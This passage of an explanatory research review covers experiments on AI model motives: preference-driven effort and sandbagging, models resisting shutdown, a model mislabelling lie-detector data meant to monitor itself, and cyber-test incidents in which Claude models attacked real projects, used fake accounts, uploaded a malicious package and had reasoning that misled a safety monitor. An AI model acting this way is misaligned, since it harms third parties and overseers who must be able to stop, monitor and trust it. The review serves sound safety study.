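For one of the two that did better, accuracy correlated with preference at 0.64, but it rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not by how much. Almost no user would notice a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427.

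The last test used longer tasks, in which models could run commands and search the web. Some were general research problems and others were hacking challenges. Slama and colleagues compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite and found no significant difference in success.

They caution that this test could not detect small effects. Each side of the comparison had 1,325 attempts at the research problems and 400 at the hacking challenges. If models succeeded about half the time and every attempt were independent, chance alone could easily produce differences of 4 percentage points on the research problems and 7 on the hacking challenges. The test is therefore evidence against a large drop in effort for disliked recipients, but it would not have detected an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

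Slama and colleagues were interested in these results because they bear on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a model's preferences have no influence on its work, it can hardly sandbag in pursuit of them. But the study did not measure sandbagging directly, according to the August 2026 summary of the paper. The researchers also kept reasoning to a minimum and did not look for deliberate plans, so a model that reasons at length about who benefits might behave differently.

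### Offering a preferred cause as a reward

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found a similar result in a larger test of effort, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between causes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The preference scales fitted to these choices were very coherent and predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average.

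The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated text from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular cause if the model's work won a competition. For each task, one version of the prompt named a cause near the top of that model's ranking and another named a cause near the bottom. Without seeing the cause, three other models judged which piece of writing was better.

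Zhou and Ackerman changed the prompts in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges chose the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| High-ranked cause against low-ranked cause | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
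| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

A preferred cause made no detectable difference to the quality of the work (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 per cent), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. But a direct plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models could evidently write better and the judges could detect the improvement.

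Models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, which complicates the conclusion that models ignore what their work will lead to. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that safety training had probably taught models to oppose, whereas most of the low-ranked causes in the main test still involved saving lives. A model might work as hard to save people from its least favoured country as from its most favoured, and reduce its effort only for causes it treats as bad. The main test would then show that a difference in rank between two good causes is too weak to affect effort, but it would not show how models respond to causes they strongly dislike.

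### Predicting conduct from a questionnaire

Suppose a questionnaire shows that the office assistant ranks one rail company above another. Slama and colleagues' results suggest that it will recommend the higher-ranked company when a traveller asks which to use, and that it may be less willing to compare companies it ranks low. The results give little reason to expect it to search the lower-ranked company's timetable carelessly. Recommending a company requires the same comparison as the questionnaire, but finding a nine o'clock train does not require comparing the companies.

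Slama and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the weak effects on work. Training models to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect their effort, or the preferences may be shallow associations that can produce a ranking but not motivate behaviour. Both explanations fit the current results. Suppressed preferences could reappear in a model with weaker training or in an ambiguous situation. Shallow preferences might never matter much, although their influence could also grow in larger models. Repeating the tests on versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training would help distinguish the two explanations.

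A model's answers can also make it look better than its actions do. In diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues found that the costs models endorsed usually predicted their decisions less well than costs fitted to those decisions. A similar gap appears in the cyber test discussed later. Reassuring questionnaire answers are therefore weak evidence that a model will act safely when it has tools and a task to finish.

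Testing behaviour directly is more reliable. An office worried about unequal effort could give the assistant identical bookings that differ only in the rail company, and count its mistakes. This takes far more data than a questionnaire. If the assistant gets about half of the hard bookings right, the office would need around 39,000 bookings per company for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. It would need only about 400 per company to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which would matter much more to the travellers.

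## Whether models that resist shutdown seek survival or misread instructions

A behavioural test can show what a model does without showing why. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models interfered with the shutdown of the computer they were working on. The models may have valued their own survival, or they may have assumed that finishing their task mattered more than the shutdown notice.

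### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In Palisade's experiment, a model solves a series of easy maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, it learns that its next request will shut the computer down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and could carry on. In the first experiments, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs, while Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 never did. Palisade later tested 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. In these runs, nobody had told the models to allow a shutdown.

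The survival explanation is that a model resists shutdown because it values its own continuation. The task explanation is that the model assumes, unless told otherwise, that finishing the problems matters more than complying with the shutdown notice. The two explanations predict different responses to three changes in the experiment.

| Change | Survival explanation | Task explanation |
|---|---|---|
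| The instructions put shutdown above the task | Some resistance remains | Resistance stops |
| The shutdown comes after the task | Resistance continues | Resistance stops |
| The shutdown is permanent | Resistance rises | Little change |

These predictions are not certain, because a model that values survival might value obedience more and so comply with a clear order. The explanations also overlap, because a model can't finish its problems once the computer is off. Some AI researchers have long argued that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may avoid shutdown without valuing survival for its own sake. A system whose only goal is the maths should behave much as the task explanation predicts.

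### Stating which instruction comes first

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran their own version of the experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs under each set of instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* counts the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem straight after the notice. With no instruction about shutdown, it did so in 7 per cent of runs. In the other 93 per cent it often just tried to submit its answers early or save them, so not all of those runs involved sabotage.

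When instructed in advance to allow a shutdown, Gemini complied 84 per cent of the time. In every other case, its reasoning mentioned the need to finish the problems or avoid losing its progress. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions so that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. Compliance rose to 100 per cent, and the same wording ended resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

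The rewrite also told the models to keep requesting problems after the notice, so it was not a clean paired edit. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently to accept the shutdown, and the strict measure counted this as a failure. Part of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore come from telling the model how to comply, rather than from telling it which instruction came first.

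A control experiment avoids this problem. The researchers restored the original instructions and sent the shutdown order only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run (1,000 for Gemini and 500 for each of the others). A model that valued its own continuation would have had as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before. This is the best evidence for the task explanation, though the models could still have had a weak preference for survival that the shutdown order overrode.

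The researchers also told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and compliance stayed at 100 per cent. Because the instructions still gave shutdown priority, the result shows that a clear order outweighed any preference for survival, but it does not rule out such a preference. Thorstad treats the news of the replacement as a reason for the shutdown, which might even make compliance easier.

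Gemini may not have expected a real shutdown. In 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without advance instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. The figure was 89 per cent for non-compliant runs with advance instructions, though there were fewer of these. If a model treats the notice as a puzzle, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if the threat were real.

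### Models that still resisted

In Palisade's larger study, clear instructions worked better on some models than on others. According to Thorstad, telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when it was also told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

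The task explanation fits GPT-5 and o3 well, but Grok 4's behavior is harder to interpret. If Grok 4 had only assumed that the task came first, telling it to accept an unfinished task should have removed most of the resistance. The strongest wording may have worked because it corrected that assumption, or because it was forceful enough to override another motive. DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so its result can't show which explanation is correct.

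The models Palisade tested also resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users', so one would expect the opposite. Neither explanation predicts this result.

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated the system-prompt version on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23 per cent in Palisade's study. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 runs. That supports DeepMind's finding, but a model that resisted 3 per cent of the time would still comply in all 100 runs about one time in twenty.

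DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clearer wording in their version of the experiment and found it less effective than their own wording. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports Palisade's conclusion that removing the ambiguity "often does not eliminate" resistance. Palisade also pointed out that models will often face conflicting instructions in real use. In February 2026, it described a similar result with a model controlling a robot, where explicit instructions reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not end it.

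The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Palisade's researchers also think the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and say they never attributed it to a general survival motive. They object mainly to the idea that one well-chosen instruction removes the behaviour everywhere.

Palisade's best evidence for a survival motive came from telling models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Its first report described a substantial increase in resistance in every model tested this way. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the later, larger study as finding only a modest increase in resistance among models that already resisted. The task explanation can account for some of this, because a model that never runs again cannot return to its problems. Promising models that another copy would finish the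 problems would help separate the two explanations. Palisade also thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

A mistaken assumption can do as much damage as a survival motive. Suppose the office manager tells the booking assistant to stop because it is buying tickets for the wrong day. If the assistant carries on because it assumes that finishing the booking takes priority, the office still pays for the tickets. DeepMind's researchers see the experiment as evidence that unclear instructions could cause accidents, not that the model was pursuing its own agenda. They also warn that users can't be sure their instructions cover every situation a model will meet.

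### Clarifying an instruction as a test of motive

The same method can test other suspicious behaviour. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, propose a general rule. If a behaviour disappears when researchers clarify the task's priorities, it was probably a product of unclear instructions. (The behaviour does not always disappear, as the cyber test discussed later shows.)

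They applied the rule to an apparent case of sandbagging. A model took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50 per cent would stop its deployment and lead developers to remove some of what it had learned. DeepSeek-R1, which could score nearly 100 per cent, scored 50 or less in about 60 per cent of runs. Its reasoning often included a quoted line saying that the testers wanted to determine "whether you can be deployed", and the conclusion that they were asking for a low score. What looks like an attempt to avoid modification may therefore be a misreading of the instructions.

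Gerson and Aditya removed that line, lengthened the document and marked the passage about consequences for models to ignore. Low scores fell to 6.5 per cent of runs. In another version, they moved the passage to a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied, and the rate fell to 4.2 per cent. Similar changes reduced o3's rate from 31.6 per cent to zero. They conclude that confusion about what the user wanted fully explains the low scores.

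That conclusion is too strong, because the edits also made the consequences easier to overlook or dismiss. A model trying to avoid modification might have stopped underperforming for that reason. A better test would leave the threat where it was and add one sentence saying the testers want the highest score the model can achieve. If the low scores then disappeared, a misunderstanding would be the more likely cause.

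### Stop requests in newer models

Experiments on models released since 2025 show that unfinished work still affects their behaviour, along with other factors. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models realistic computing tasks with a tempting shortcut, which in some tasks meant tampering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these. Blocking the official way to finish raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, whereas telling models that their existence was at stake had no comparable effect. This favours the explanation that models act to finish the task rather than to survive, although each version of the experiment had only 210 runs, too few to rule out a small effect from the threat to their existence.

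A model can also ignore a stop request because it assumes the request is not genuine. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. In the main experiment, the models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator, but in an earlier version they had no way to check. The table shows how often the models failed to stop during tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line problems.

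| Model | Signature check available | No signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

The version with signatures also spelled out how to stop, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of trust. Models are sometimes right to be cautious about unsigned requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid a stop request in the data that a model was reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Claude Fable 5 in one.

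Some models kept working even after confirming that a shutdown request was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified the signature and then postponed the shutdown because it had not submitted a finished repair. In another, it was told to stop because its budget was nearly spent, and it treated this as a reason to finish quickly. Other failures look like simple mistakes. In recordings of real software developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses.

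Zhang and colleagues found signs of both survival-seeking and misread instructions. They asked 15 models to make decisions about themselves, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand their work to a replacement. The models argued against, delayed or blocked the outcome the user needed in 26.4 per cent of runs, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates come mostly from scenarios designed to encourage resistance, and they include runs in which the model protested and then complied.

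In 12 of the scenarios, the researchers changed one pressure at a time. When the model faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, resistance that cited the model's own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of runs, while resistance that cited the task stayed at 12 per cent. Making the work less likely to fail without the model halved the resistance that cited the task but did not change the resistance that cited the model's fate. The models' stated reasons may be wrong, but if they were unrelated to the causes of resistance, we would not expect the two kinds of resistance to respond so differently to these changes.

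Other comparisons didn't rely on stated reasons. In one, a model labelled transcripts as honest or deceptive to help train a lie detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21 per cent of runs when the detector would monitor the model itself, and in 7 per cent when the detector would monitor another AI system or a human employee. The task explanation does not predict this difference, because the labelling work was the same. In another, models resisted deleting themselves and their memory in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Concern for the clinic is a more natural explanation for this than survival.

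Models' suspicion that they are being tested probably does not explain most of this resistance. Two of the three models with readable reasoning called almost every run a test and still resisted. Telling models that they were in an evaluation reduced resistance only from 68 to 60 per cent. An engineer might prevent many of the cases in which models resist in order to finish their work by making clear that shutdown takes priority over the task, but would have little reason to expect this to produce more accurate labels for the lie detector.

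## Whether a false belief explains an attack during a cyber test

Clear instructions ended the resistance to shutdown in some models, which suggests that those models had misunderstood what people wanted. A misunderstanding does not seem to explain a more serious event in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model's reasoning described the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, as a simulated character in the exercise. But when the institute's researchers replayed the test with a great deal of evidence against this assumption, the model kept attacking.

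### An attack on a stranger's project

Mythos 5's task was to find a piece of data hidden in a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

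XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst of these runs. The model first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then inferred that the target system got software from GitHub, a public site where developers share code, and chose a project there without properly checking that it was related to the exercise. It submitted a malicious change and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When reviewers objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to put the malicious code back. The change was never approved, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

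Some of the test's instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack by the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, which an assumption about simulated people does not explain. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

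### Editing the model's notes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used this step to change what the model knew. They had Mythos 5 summarise its work just before it submitted the malicious change, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones such as "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Others stated directly that the maintainer was not an authorised target, that the attack would affect real people, or that it would not lead to the hidden data.

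The researchers gave the model each edited summary, then either let it resume the task for up to 50 turns or asked it a direct question, such as whether attacking would harm a real person. Another model simulated the results of every command, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and varied which clarifications they included.

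The direct questions make this a better experiment than the edits alone would be. If the model had simply kept attacking, it might have overlooked the new information or not believed it. But after about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. It nevertheless continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. If its true rate of attack at that level were below about 89 per cent, 25 attacks in 25 runs would be very unlikely. ("Attack" here includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one.)

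The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned that an explicit order did not always work. The 22 runs without an attack are just as informative, because the 16 edits had already told the model that the maintainer was a real person and not an authorised target. The new section mainly added an order, so a lack of information was probably not why the model had continued the attack.

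However, the edited summary still listed the attack among the model's next steps, which contradicted the clarifications, and the model could have been following that list. A careful person would stop and check if their notes described someone as an uninvolved stranger but also included a plan to trick them, so the contradiction is a poor excuse. But it does make it harder to tell from this test what the attack depended on. Rewriting the next steps to agree with the clarifications would show how much of the behaviour came from the list.

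The timing of the direct questions is also a problem, because the model answered them at the start of a replay and the attack could come many turns later. When the researchers questioned it after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 edits, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. It may therefore have returned to the false assumption by the time it attacked.

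Nothing the model had found since then seems to justify the change. In 18 of the runs, another Claude model judged that the new evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence pointed toward a link in one run and neither way in six. The false assumption may have helped sustain the attack, but the model kept returning to that assumption for some reason other than evidence.

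### Arguments that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning it reasoned towards the conclusion that let it carry on instead of the one the evidence supported. The reasoning in the hiring and loan tests often left out what had changed the decision, whereas here Mythos 5 gave reasons that did not support its conclusion.

The researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of argument in the responses that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90 per cent of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that an AI agent ran the project, but many human developers use Claude to help write code. Other arguments were circular. In 34 per cent of responses, for example, the model argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise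 because the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12 per cent, it argued that the environment was fake because the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument the researchers found also favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems, because the researchers knew the maintainer was real and could easily have overlooked bad arguments for that conclusion. Judges who did not know whether the maintainer was real would have given a fairer count.

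Motivated reasoning also can't explain every attack, because in many runs the models gave no justification. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the replays that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic disclosed a separate group of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during three cyber tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic first gave the simpler explanation, that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and retracted that explanation. The company wrote that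 it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

Different assumptions seem to have mattered in different incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often, so its false assumption that it had permission explains much of what it did.

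An unreleased research model concluded that it was using a replica of the internet and broke into several unrelated systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. But in replays from that point, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. When the researchers added a statement to its reasoning saying that the situation was real, it backed off every time. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

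In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called all this a simulation.

Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5 to test whether the model could have known better. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1 per cent as a sign of the real internet. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original prompt said there was no internet access and the copies saw each item without that context. But that false statement was a poor reason to keep dismissing contrary evidence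 for hours.

The order of events is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the package, that figure was near zero. If the model had chosen this plan because it believed everything was simulated, we would expect it to deny the risk most firmly when it made the choice.

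### Evidence, orders and recent reminders

Anthropic also edited the PyPI run and let the model continue. The table sets these results beside the institute's.

| What the researchers added | Study | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 clarifications about the maintainer | Järviniemi and colleagues | Attacked in 25 of 25 runs |
| The same, plus an order not to attack | Järviniemi and colleagues | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |
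| Technical signs that the internet was real | Anthropic | Pursued the plan about 45% of the time, the same as without them |
| A line stating that the target was on the public internet and not a replica | Anthropic | Never used the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the latest message | Anthropic | Stopped in 90% of runs |
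| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Anthropic | Stopped in 40% of runs |

When the model was about to commit to the plan, the technical signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its actions hardly changed. In one replay, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that it might be looking at the real PyPI.

One plain line stopped the original plan in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 clarifications failed in the institute's, and timing may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest output, before the model had committed to uploading the package. The institute's edits were in a summary of an attack already under way, and the model then had up to 50 turns to return to it. XenoSpectrum describes a similar pattern in the October analyses, where recognising harm early made an attack less likely, but the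 model almost never stopped once an attack had begun.

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also biased how the model read new evidence. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model could see that it had already carried on afterwards, and it may have taken that as a sign that the reminder did not apply, which would be a more ordinary explanation for part of the effect. In either case, Mythos 5 behaved as if it followed the rule "continue with the current plan unless something recent and explicit forbids it", which predicts these results better than "attack only simulated targets".

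### Looking for doubt in the activations

If Mythos 5 was writing that its environment was simulated while representing it internally as real, the false belief would be an even worse explanation of the attack. Anthropic looked for such a mismatch in the September study, mainly with a tool that translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the tool works. One copy of a language model describes a set of activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations, but it does not directly reward them for being true.

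In the PyPI run, the model called the environment simulated in the text accompanying 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the model expressed no doubt in the surrounding text. A second tool detected representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences where the model called the environment simulated (11.6 per cent of positions) than in similar text (8.2 per cent).

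Anthropic rightly considers this evidence weak. The translation tool sometimes produces made-up details, and to interpret the 19 per cent we would need to know how often it produces the same description when a test is simulated. The tool also described some of the model's answers to questions as rationalisations, but a description like "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise an answer that openly argues for continuing. Even an accurate sign of doubt would not show that the doubt had any influence, because a model can register something without using it, as with the fare and the order of the trains. The edited replays are better evidence because they measured what changed the model's actions.

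### Why the answers and the actions differ

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. This would explain how the same model could call an attack harmful and then carry it out. A similar gap appeared in medical diagnosis, where models endorsed costs that did not match their decisions. The difference in training would not explain why the model's bad arguments all favoured continuing. Convenient reasoning could explain that, and both explanations could be true, since a model could have learned good answers from one kind of training and convenient reasoning from another.

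The questions might also remind the model of a risk it would not otherwise have considered, in which case asking about harm during the task should make it more careful. Anthropic's follow-up questions suggest that a reminder is not enough. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent of these cases, and in 56 per cent it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. However, many of the admissions were only of a small chance, such as 10 per cent, so these results don't quite show how the model acts when it accepts that it is harming someone.

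The command results in the institute's replays were invented, so Mythos 5 may have attacked because it recognised this and knew that no one would be hurt. But the possibility that the replay wasn't real came up in its reasoning in only 9 per cent of replays. It may have had doubts that it didn't write down, but those could not explain the original attack, which took place on the real internet.

The two organisations differ over where the motivated reasoning came from. The institute's researchers hypothesise that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish the task, but they had no detailed information about the training and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic examined its training runs and found examples of biased reasoning. The rate did not rise as training went on, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the training tasks were not directly encouraging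 it. This counts against the simplest version of the institute's hypothesis, but the model could still have picked up the habit earlier and kept it through later training.

Whatever its cause, this kind of reasoning makes a model harder to supervise. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It found that the monitor would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards that can block actions as they happen would have caught the incident.

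### Eight models in 100 scenarios

Most of the other models in the institute's replays had the same problem to a lesser degree. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 all frequently continued the attack even when given summaries that led them to say, when asked, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never did this. The result partly depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and actions was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

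All of those replays started in the middle of one attack that Mythos 5 had planned. To find out whether models would begin such an attack themselves, Järviniemi and colleagues had an automated system write 100 simulated cyber challenges. Each started with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge by permitted means. The table shows how often each model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it did not.

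| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
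| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same priorities might attack more often. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

In the replays, Opus 5 often continued an attack that was already under way, but it tried to deliver malicious code in only 1 per cent of the new scenarios. The measures differ because the replays also counted preparation. Still, the contrast fits the idea that models are more likely to continue a harmful plan they find in their notes than to start one.

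Rates also vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's own simulated challenge, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in roughly 30 per cent. The two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true here. These figures support ranking Mythos 5 as the worst of the models, but neither 1 per cent nor 30 per cent is a reliable estimate of how often Opus 5 would attack in ordinary use.

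### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness can distort such results by making a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model may attack more freely than it would in reality if it recognises that its targets are fake, but it may behave better than usual if it recognises that researchers are testing its conduct.

GPT-6 Astra illustrates the first problem. In 89 per cent of its runs in the 100 scenarios, its reasoning included the claim that the results of its commands were fabricated. The same claim appeared in 24 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and in fewer than 10 per cent of every other model's. The replays were meant to test whether a model would attack someone it had good reason to think was real. If Astra thought the whole environment was made up, editing a summary to describe the maintainer as real could not test this. The institute's researchers therefore left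 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays.

They kept it in the 100 scenarios, where its attacks still went beyond its assigned task. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a separate pre-release test in which the model also attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Both results show that Astra would exceed its instructions in what it took to be a simulation, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would knowingly harm a stranger.

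A model's claim that its environment is simulated should not fully excuse its behaviour, since Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people. OpenAI has also found such claims in 0.76 per cent of its models' real work inside the company. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says that nothing is real.

Opus 5.5 never attacked in either experiment, perhaps because better training had taught it to leave outsiders alone. But its reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, and models that recognised such a test generally did not attack. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs in the 100 scenarios, so the two models were in effect responding to different situations.

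XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute emphasise different explanations for the better behaviour of Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while the institute says it can't rule out evaluation awareness. Anthropic has some evidence for its view. In the September study, adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training had not covered. This shows that such training can help, but not that it explains Opus 5.5's restraint.

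Opus 5.5 also made no attacks in any runs where it did not mention a test, which slightly favours the training explanation. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this in the activations of Opus 4.6. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 36 per cent of Opus 5.5's audit transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5 and 43 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.2.

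Those audits covered different situations from the institute's tests, and the readings do not show what the models would have done if they had been unaware of being tested. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of this. Researchers could test it by suppressing the activations that represent being tested, checking that the model can still do the task, and running the 100 scenarios again. If Opus 5.5 still left outsiders alone, its training would probably explain more of its restraint.
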